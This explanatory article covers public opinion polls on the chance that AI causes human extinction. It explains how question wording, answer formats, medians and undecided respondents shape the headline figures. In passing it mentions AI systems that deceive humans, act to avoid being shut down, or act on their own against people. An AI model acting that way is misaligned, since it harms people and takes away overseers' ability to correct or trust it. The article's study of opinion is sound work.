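# Public estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and how they depend on the question

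## What is being asked when people estimate the chance that AI ends humanity?

Some researchers and company heads think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone on Earth. In most of their scenarios, people either use a very capable system to make weapons, such as an engineered disease, or lose control of a system that then acts against them. Nobody knows how likely either scenario is, but pollsters and academics have been asking the public since at least 2022.

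Surveys about whether AI will end humanity have produced very different results, but they asked different questions, so it helps to know what each one asked before comparing them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a survey of several hundred people for a 2022 forecasting study, the typical answer for extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers asked the same people again in a different form, the typical answer was 1 in 30 million, as Ezra Karger, who led the study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

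### A probability for something that can happen only once

An insurer can put a 40-year-old's chance of dying within the year at some fraction of a percent because many people have been 40 and a known share of them died within the year. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and can happen at most once. Philosophers call this difficulty the "problem of the single case." If a probability is just a count of past cases, then an unrepeatable event either has no probability or can only have a probability of 0 or 1.

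The usual solution is to treat the probability as a fact about the person who states it: their degree of belief that the event will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this view back past the 1920s to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a way to measure degrees of belief. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If you would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at 5p, your probability for the event is 5%.

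The betting test doesn't work for extinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one man in Britain marked the solar eclipse of August 1999 by betting on the end of the world, and stood to win a million pounds. Even a person certain of doom would pay nothing for that bet, since there would be nobody to pay out and nothing to buy. The standard solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not any bet takes place. Survey researchers instead ask people directly for the chance of extinction.

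Subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another. It is inconsistent to think extinction by 2100 is more likely than extinction by 2200, since the later date includes the earlier one, but an answer of 90% or one in a billion breaks no rule by itself. Psychologists have found that people often break even the consistency rules. De Finetti also assumed that each person has exactly one fair price for a bet. Many people will have only a vague range, or no view at all until an interviewer asks for one, but a survey with one answer box records a single number for each of them.

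No one can check these estimates later, either. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them, and anyone can check after a few months whether it did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes extinction as a domain with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if people are asked about a set of one-in-a-billion events, in all likelihood none will happen, so someone who said 1% and someone who said one in a million will look equally accurate.

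AI researchers call these guesses "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". A degree of belief can fairly be described as a gut feeling, and this is a problem only if the feeling changes whenever somebody rephrases the question.

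### Worry, words and numbers

Most surveys on the subject use one of three kinds of question.

Pollsters often ask how concerned people are. Quinnipiac let respondents say they were very concerned, somewhat concerned, not so concerned or not concerned at all. Questions like this are easy to answer, and they are useful for tracking opinion over time or comparing groups if the wording stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, for example, compares answers from 2023 and 2026. But concern depends on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. Few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, so someone who puts AI extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. Another person might think it 30% likely and choose "not so concerned", perhaps because it seems a long way off or because they think nothing can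 be done. The 73% therefore can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

Asking people to describe the likelihood in words comes closer to asking for an estimate. Respondents choose from a list that might run from "very likely" to "not at all likely", or they rate the risk as high, moderate or low. This wording removes some of the emotion and shows which way opinion leans, but not how far, because each respondent decides what the words mean. "Moderate risk" is especially ambiguous because it could mean a moderate chance of total disaster or a fair chance of a less severe one.

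Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a good example of how much people's words about a risk can differ from the number they put on it. A New York Times podcast had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, Khan wanted to be an optimist and lean towards lower risk, but her answer was "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." A poll that offered only verbal options might well have recorded her answer as "not very likely", along with those of people who meant one in a million.

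The third way is to ask for a number, using an empty box, a slider or a phrase to complete. Researchers can use numbers to rank the risk against others, compare answers with specialists' forecasts and multiply the probability by the size of a loss. They can't do this with an answer like "somewhat concerned". But a number may look more precise than the respondent intended. Researchers can't tell from the data whether someone answered "15%" after an hour's thought or within two seconds, out of embarrassment.

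Reporters often switch between likelihood, risk and fear. In September 2026 Politico published a poll on the likelihood that AI would bring humanity to an end. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), referred to risk, and the line beneath it specified "moderate risk". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented the same poll as a finding about fear. People who see a moderate risk may be terrified, but finding out would require a separate question.

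### What counts as the end of humanity

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described the Politico poll as about the odds of "extinction", while other outlets wrote "destroy humanity". The two terms are close enough in meaning for ordinary conversation, but may not be for a survey.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting study that Karger led, has about the most precise definitions in use. Extinction meant that humans die out or that the world population falls below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists in the risks and others "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. *Subjective-probability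 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The participants thought AI extinction was much less likely than an AI catastrophe. In the summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2.13% and their median for AI extinction is 0.38%. The AI specialists' medians are 12% and 3%. With much the same people answering both questions, the medians for catastrophe were four to six times those for extinction. The participants' discussions help explain the difference. One argument was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of hunting them down.

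Some estimates cover outcomes other than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for AI, one of the best-known estimates, is the chance of an "existential catastrophe", meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent dictatorship over billions of living people could qualify. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects equating the term with human extinction, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. For the same reason, if a survey question about extinction from any cause gives no date, the correct answer is close to 100%. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that "global catastrophic risk", another common term, has no single precise definition. According to Axios, "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others.

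Pollsters use even looser phrases. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but a threat can exist without killing anyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and a single injury would count as such harm. Phrases this loose could cover outcomes short of extinction, such as an AI-designed disease that kills a billion people in a year while the other seven billion recover.

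| Wording | What has to happen | Does the disease count? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (XPT) | Population falls below 5,000 | No |
| Catastrophe (XPT) | Over 10% of people die within five years | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Humanity permanently loses its long-term potential | No, given the recovery |
| "Destroy humanity" | Unspecified | Up to the respondent |
| "Threaten human survival" (Quinnipiac) | A threat, carried out or not | Probably |
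| Act on their own to harm people (CBS News) | Some harm to someone | Only if the AI acted unprompted |

### Percentages, "1 in X" and orders of magnitude

Surveys that ask for numbers mainly have respondents either give a percentage from 0 to 100 or fill in the blank in "a 1 in X chance". Dividing 100 by the percentage gives X, and dividing 100 by X gives the percentage. So 5% is 1 in 20, 2% is 1 in 50, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 263, and 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%.

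Coin tosses make that last figure easier to grasp. The probability of five heads in a row is about 3%, and of eight in a row about 0.4%. A probability of 1 in 30 million is roughly that of twenty-five heads in a row.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. From 5% to 0.5% is one order of magnitude, and from 5% to 1 in 30 million is a little over six. On a chart with a percentage axis, 0.5% and 1 in 30 million would both look like zero, but they are very different when making a decision. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number who would die), and a chance of 1 in 30 million corresponds to about 270.

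### One set of answers, three headlines

Suppose ten people give these percentages for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 0, 0.001, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 50 and 90.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten people, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 2% and 5%, which is 3.5%. The mean, the ordinary average, is the total of 209 divided by ten, or about 21%. Four of the ten people gave 10% or more. An editor could truthfully write that the typical person sees a 3.5% chance of extinction, that the average estimate is about one in five, or that 40% of people think the chance is at least one in ten.

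The mean is so high because three people, who answered 50, 50 and 90, supply 190 of the 209 points. If the person who said 90 had said 20 instead, the mean would drop to 14% and the median would stay the same. This stability is a large part of the case for medians, which the XPT uses as its headline figures. Real answers are at least as scattered as these invented ones. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, reports that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk of AI extinction at exactly zero.

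The mean also depends on the format. Excluding the person who answered 0, which can't be written as "1 in X", the other nine answers average 23%. Writing the same nine answers as 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and so on, and averaging the Xs, gives about 1 in 11,000, or 0.009%. The results differ because the most worried people dominate the first calculation, while the least worried person dominates the second. The median of the nine is the same in both formats, 5% or 1 in 20.

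But the median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are, which can matter. It would be 3.5% even if the top four answers were all 100%. Someone who had to act on the ten respondents' combined opinion, and thought each equally likely to be right, should use the mean of the percentages. The median is better for describing what a typical person believes, and is best read alongside the share of people who answered above some threshold.

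### Who is answering

Pollsters build a weighted national sample by recruiting adults from across a country and counting members of under-represented groups more heavily, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. The XPT's researchers found their public respondents on one such panel, Prolific. A self-selected audience is whoever chose to turn up.

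In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate afterwards was 70%, compared with 2% in the Prolific survey. But the Harvard question covered "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and was conditional on AI development going ahead unimpeded. We therefore cannot tell from the two medians how much of the gap is due to the respondents, the outcome or the condition.

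## What do recent polls find, and why do their headline figures differ?

National pollsters sample a whole country, which avoids the problem of the Harvard audience, but their results also vary widely. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% of Americans picked AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll covered by Android Central, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Politico's poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's found that 73% were concerned.

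| Poll | Dates | US sample | Question and answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Pick up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% picked robots or AI |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
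| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| YouGov | September 2026 | Adults | How concerned people are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
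| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

A person with a single view of the risk could count towards some of these headline figures and not others. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% might well tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell Politico that the risk is significant, which would count towards the 73% and the 63%. But they wouldn't tell The Argument that extinction is likely, since they put the chance of survival at 90%, so they wouldn't count towards the 27%. They might also leave AI off YouGov's list because nuclear war, climate change and pandemics seem like bigger threats, in which case they wouldn't count towards the 16%.

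### Concern about a scenario

Asking about concern isn't the only reason Quinnipiac's figure is high. YouGov also asks Americans how concerned they are, with similar answer options. Its national figure in September 2026 must have been well below 73%, unless moderates were far more worried than both liberals and conservatives.

The figures most likely differ because the pollsters described different events. Quinnipiac asked about systems that might pose a threat, while YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race. YouGov also surveys its panel online, while Quinnipiac has traditionally used telephone interviewers, and some people answer differently when they are talking to someone.

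Quinnipiac's other results give some reason to doubt that the 73% reflects concern about survival specifically. In March 2026, its poll found 80% of Americans concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned. In September, 38% were very concerned about the threat to human survival. The match may be a coincidence, since the polls were six months apart, with a lot of alarming news in between. But we would also expect it if many people feel a general unease about AI and express it whenever a pollster brings up something serious.

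Two polls from April 2023 show how much the phrasing of a question about worry can affect the answers. On 3 April, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Eleven days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults, partly to replicate and extend YouGov's work. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Extinction would be one of those effects, so it seems odd that more people were concerned about it than worried about negative effects in general.

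The results make more sense if the two questions measured different things. How much someone worries depends partly on habit, and most people probably thought little about AI in April 2023. When a question names a particular disaster, people think about it and then report their reaction. YouGov's wording also presupposes a "possibility" to be concerned about, although "if at all" makes it easier to say no.

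### What people mean by "likely" and "moderate"

People readily call possible causes of extinction "somewhat likely". In an older YouGov poll that had Americans rate nine such causes, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said so of an act of God, 44% of AI, and 25% of an alien invasion.

The 70% and 62% add up to 132%, so at least 32% of respondents must have given that answer for both nuclear weapons and an act of God. Because humanity can be wiped out only once, these people can't consistently have meant that each cause was more likely than not, unless they expected the two to work together. Many of them probably meant something closer to "I wouldn't rule it out".

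The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll includes everyone who answered "somewhat likely". Android Central reports that 61% in the same poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, because people could do terrible damage with an AI less intelligent than they are. But most readers probably don't imagine that future when they see a headline about AI destroying humanity.

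The Argument's figure is about half of Yahoo's, although both polls were about likelihood. "Extinct" is a stricter word than "destroy", which could cover the collapse of civilisation. The Argument also polled registered voters, who are older on average than adults as a whole, and older people are less inclined to name AI as a threat. But age can't explain much of the 26-point gap if the youngest and oldest groups differ by only 10 points, as they did in YouGov's August 2025 poll, where 21% of people under 30 picked AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. Measuring the effect of each change in wording would take a split-sample experiment, in which a pollster gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one sample.

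Politico's 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate". An equally accurate headline could have left them out and reported that 37% of Americans see a significant or almost certain risk. The answer options also mix two scales, since "almost certain" describes a probability while "moderate" and "significant" describe the size of a risk.

Responses to policy questions also depend on the options offered. In Politico's poll, 48% of respondents favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing it. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen to slow down if they could.

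### People who aren't sure

A headline figure can also depend on how the pollster treats people who have no opinion. In the Politico poll, besides the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The remaining 15% couldn't answer. If Politico had left them out, the share seeing at least a moderate risk would have been 74%.

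In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction, 40% were not concerned and 13% weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure would have turned the concerned minority into a 53% majority.

Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no answer to the question about survival, while 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The survival question was probably easier because it asked about concern, so people could answer by consulting their feelings, whereas the question about daily life required them to weigh benefits against harms. The difference is unlikely to mean that more people have a settled view of human extinction than of their own daily lives.

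### "Realistic", "could" and "without proper safeguards"

On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The outcome is clear, but respondents had to decide for themselves how likely it must be to count as realistic. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction could call it realistic, just as a house fire is realistic enough to insure against. Another person with the same estimate could call it unrealistic because it probably won't happen. We therefore can't compare the British answers with any American percentage in the table to tell which country is more pessimistic.

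Adding a condition can make a pessimistic answer easier to give. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought such AI would very likely cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This is far above The Argument's 27%, even though "very likely" is stronger than "likely". But significant harm is much less than extinction, and the condition raises the figure a lot, because people who expect companies to use proper safeguards can still agree that AI would be dangerous without them.

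Headline writers sometimes change the strength of a claim as well. Jain's title has 25% of voters thinking that AI "could" end humanity, whereas the respondents said that extinction was likely, which is a much bolder opinion. (The title's figure is 25% rather than 27% because it leaves out voters who also named AI as one of their top two issues.)

### Lists, statements and earlier questions

AI's figure was lowest in the August 2025 poll, at 16%, because AI had to compete with other threats. Respondents could choose at most three causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. A person could think AI extinction quite likely and still leave AI out because three other causes seemed likelier. Someone else could choose AI while thinking extinction from any cause was extremely unlikely. The 16% therefore reflects how AI ranks among people's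 fears, rather than how likely they think it is to kill everyone.

The competition also distorts comparisons between groups. Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans were more worried about it. Climate change was the choice of 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans, so a majority of Democrats had at most two choices left for other threats. If YouGov had asked about each threat separately, the difference might have vanished or reversed.

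Some researchers instead ask people whether they agree or disagree with statements, which can make the public look much less worried. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should disagree with the statement that AI will wipe out humanity, since they think it is probably false. In a tally of agreement, they would look the same as someone who thinks the whole idea is nonsense.

Agree/disagree items can exaggerate fear if the statement is gloomy, or reassurance if it is cheerful, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, especially if they have no firm opinion or want to finish quickly. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence. A careful questionnaire includes statements of both kinds, but in most cases it is better to ask directly how likely the event is.

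Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers by changing what people have in mind. The Future of Life Institute's survey also tested whether people knew that AI systems can deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone who answered those items just before a question about harm would have had two worrying facts fresh in their memory, but extinction might seem far-fetched after a series of questions about AI tutors and medical scans. In YouGov's published questionnaire from August 2025, the list of extinction threats comes before all the items about AI, so those items couldn't have influenced the 16%.

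### The warnings of September 2026

The Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac polls all came out during an unusually public argument about AI risk. Landymore reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in the second week of September and accused it of "gambling with our lives". The researcher said the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk both endorsed the idea.

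Two Anthropic employees who work on AI development put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%, according to Sputnik. President Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk and continued to treat AI as an economic priority.

Public First carried out Politico's poll within days of this. The Express Tribune reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Someone who believes that the people building a technology sincerely fear it has a fairly good reason to fear it too, even without technical knowledge.

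The Argument found that 27% of Americans were frightened in June, and Politico found 63% in September. These results don't show that the warnings frightened more people, because the two polls asked different questions and Yahoo/YouGov had already found 53% almost a year earlier. Without a June poll that used Politico's wording, or a September poll that used The Argument's, we can't tell how much of the 36-point difference is a real change in opinion. Politico's "moderate" category alone could account for most of it, since removing that category brings the gap down to 10 points.

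Quinnipiac asked one of its March questions again in September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which it describes as little changed. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about everyday uses, but the warnings don't seem to have turned the public against AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, both also from September, instead report growing concern. Both titles refer to AI's risks or effects in general, so neither shows whether more people now expect extinction.

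### The same question from 2023 to 2026

The best evidence of change is YouGov's question about the end of the human race, because the pollster has repeated it with the same wording. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned (20,810 respondents), and in November 2023 the figure was 43% (1,989 respondents). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults. In June 2025, another YouGov poll found 43% again.

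Sampling error could explain much of the fall from 46% to 43%, but probably not the fall to 36%. The series also began at an unusual moment of public alarm. Less than two weeks before the April 2023 poll, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the letter received heavy news coverage. Comparing only April 2023 with a later date would miss the dip in between.

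The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A group of a few hundred respondents typically has a margin of error of around five or six points, so the rise among liberals is far too large to be chance, but the one-point fall among conservatives could easily be.

These two dates don't show when liberals became more worried, but some of the political split probably came before the September warnings. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The question didn't name AI. Among Democrats, 46% were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans.

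In other September polls, the left was also more worried than the right, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to say AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, so the 10-point gap came from people who saw a moderate or significant risk. The gap was 24 points in YouGov's poll, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

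It isn't clear why only liberals have become more concerned. Trump's dismissal of the danger may have made AI risk seem like a cause for his opponents. Conservatives were no less concerned in 2026 than in 2023, though his dismissal may have offset a rise that would otherwise have happened. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 concerns about AI, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its measure covered issues as different as inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so the total might not show a political divide over extinction.

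### Which comparisons hold up

YouGov's trend is sound because the question stayed the same, and changing even a word or two can spoil a comparison. In the early 2026 poll about "a technology", 41% of all respondents were concerned, slightly below the 43% who were concerned about AI in June 2025. The 2026 figure should be at least as high, because "a technology" covers AI as well as other threats such as nuclear weapons. The drop might reflect a real decline or chance, or "a technology" might not bring anything frightening to mind. Because the wording differs, the 41% doesn't belong on the same chart as the figures for AI.

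Comparing groups within a single poll avoids differences in question wording and timing. In YouGov's older poll on nine threats, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. The Future of Life Institute found that people who scored well on its knowledge test were more likely than others to consider AI's risks a good reason not to develop it. People more familiar with AI were more worried in all three surveys, even though the questions differed, so the link is probably real.

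This doesn't mean that learning about AI makes people afraid of it. Anxious people may read more about AI, and age could explain part of the pattern. In August 2025, 34% of Americans under 30 told YouGov that they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over, and younger people were also more likely to pick AI as a cause of extinction. Comparisons over time are also difficult because far more people use AI in 2026 than in 2023, so a change in the average user's opinion could simply reflect new users joining.

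Comparing two dangers within one poll is useful for the same reason. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A poll that mentioned only AI acting on its own would leave out the danger that worries more Americans.

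## What percentages do people give, and how does a 0-to-100 scale shape them?

Asking for a percentage should avoid the ambiguity of words like "likely" or "moderate". Only a handful of surveys have done this, and most of those asked about extinction from any cause rather than from AI. Their medians range from 1 in 10 million to 15%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the event and deadline they asked about, but much of it comes from whether people answered with a box, a list or a slider.

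### Extinction from any cause

The largest cross-national survey produced some of the highest estimates. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, asked 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia how likely it was that humans would be "wiped out" in the next 100 years. Respondents chose one of eleven steps, from 0 for no chance or almost none to 10 for practical certainty. The average was about 25%, and 24% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more. That share was highest in the US (30%) and lowest in the UK (19%).

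Most people were less gloomy than the average suggests, with 61% across the four countries choosing one of the three lowest steps (20% or less). They also distinguished between extinction and lesser disasters, as 54% saw at least an even chance that "our existing way of life" would end within the century. But Randle and Eckersley thought the answers more likely expressed a general uncertainty and fear about the future than considered assessments of particular risks. People who worried more about their own health, money and relationships did tend to give higher numbers for extinction, although the correlation was weak (0.23).

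Spencer Greenberg, a social science researcher, got much lower answers in 2017 from users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. According to *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the median in his first survey was a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction within 50 years. He repeated the survey three times and got higher medians each time; the highest was 1 in 100. The surveys with the lowest and highest medians used identical wording and each had more than 200 respondents.

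Across Greenberg's surveys, the median varied by a factor of 100,000 while the means stayed between 11% and 18%, even though the median is usually the steadier of the two. Respondents picked from a list of 18 probabilities, six of them below 1%. In the first survey, at least half must have chosen 1 in 10 million or lower. In the survey with the highest median, between 30% and 39% did. Few people chose anything between 1 in 10 million and 1%, so a drop of perhaps 10 to 20 points in the share at the very bottom was enough to move the median from one end of that range to the other.

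*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a follow-up survey that tested whether Randle and Eckersley had got higher numbers because "wiped out" sounds more violent than "extinct". In July 2018, 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk typed a number into the sentence "There is a ___ percent chance". Some were asked about humans going extinct and others about being wiped out, and the answers didn't differ significantly. The median estimate for the next 100 years was 5% and the mean was 16%.

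*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. An earlier version of the paper, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, gives a US median of 5% for extinction this century, the same as the Mechanical Turk figure. Respondents thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority. A literal 5% chance that everyone dies already seems like a strong reason to make prevention the highest priority, so some respondents may have meant only that extinction was unlikely.

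| Survey | Respondents | Extinction from | Period | Answer format | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randle and Eckersley | 2,073 adults in four countries, 2013 | Any cause | 100 years | Eleven labelled steps | 20% or less | About 25% |
| Greenberg (four surveys) | Mechanical Turk users, 2017 | Any cause | 50 years | List of 18 options | 0.00001% to 1% | 11% to 18% |
| *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* | 395 Mechanical Turk users, 2018 | Any cause | 100 years | Typed percentage | 5% | 16% |

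### Percentages for AI

The main percentage estimate for AI still comes from June 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance.

Oddly, the median for AI alone was three times the 5% that people gave for all causes together. The surveys reached different people five years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. The 2023 poll also showed respondents a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Anyone who read it before giving a number had just been told by experts to take the danger seriously. The XPT's public survey, which recruited from the same online panel, had a median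 of 2%.

Two months before the June survey, Rethink Priorities offered answers in words rather than numbers and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June, half gave a probability of 15% or more. General worry about AI hardly changed between the two surveys. Unless many people changed their minds about extinction in those two months, at least 16% of Americans would have given both answers. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer with probabilities may not fully grasp what the numbers imply.

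Few percentage estimates are available from 2025 and 2026. YouGov, Politico, The Argument, CBS News and Quinnipiac all gave respondents verbal answer options instead. The Harvard audience gave percentages, but it was self-selected. *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project that started in May 2025, calls the scientific literature on public views of extinction "scanty" and plans nationally representative surveys.

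### When 50% means "I don't know"

In the 1990s, researchers noticed too many 50s in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The number 50 was more common than nearby numbers like 40 and 60, though it should have been about as common if answers reflected what people believed. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) called this spike a "blip".

They argued that some people write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which often means "I have no idea" or "it could go either way", and don't necessarily believe that half of all women die of breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found in two studies that the blip at 50 appeared when people had to come up with their own number and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit response options. Listing the options shows people that there are plenty of low answers, which they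 may not think of when "fifty-fifty" comes to mind so easily.

The blip at 50 is probably a bigger problem for questions about extinction than for most health questions. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) found more 50s for one-off events than for events with a known frequency in a population. Extinction would be a one-off event, whereas people asked about lung cancer can at least try to remember how many smokers they know who got it.

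How often people answer 50 varies a lot with the task. In a later experiment, 1,202 adults in the US and Canada read a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians and used a 0-to-100 slider to show what probability they thought the analyst had in mind. Some people read only that an outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", some read only a numerical range, such as 60% to 90%, and some read both. Among the 902 people who had seen a full table matching the words to numbers, 156 (17%) answered within one point of 50.

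Fifty-fifty answers were much more common among people who were given only a word. In that group, the median was close to 50% whether the report used "likely" or "unlikely". After the researchers removed the fifty-fifty answers, both medians fell within the ranges in the table.

The researchers also asked for the lowest and highest probability that the analyst could have had in mind. Among the people who saw only words, 11% answered within a point of 50 and gave practically no range around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. A person who is merely unsure should give a wide range, perhaps from 10 to 90, so these people may have found it hard to turn a verbal probability into a number at all.

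The slider began at 0, so respondents had to move it to answer 50. If it had begun in the middle, a 50 could have meant an even chance, "I don't know" or a skipped question. The blip at 50 can therefore persist even when people see the whole range from 0 to 100, although the explicit scale removed it in 1999.

A simple alternative is to ask people whether they know the chances. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying within the next ten years, then say whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Answers from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they contained less information about the actual risk.

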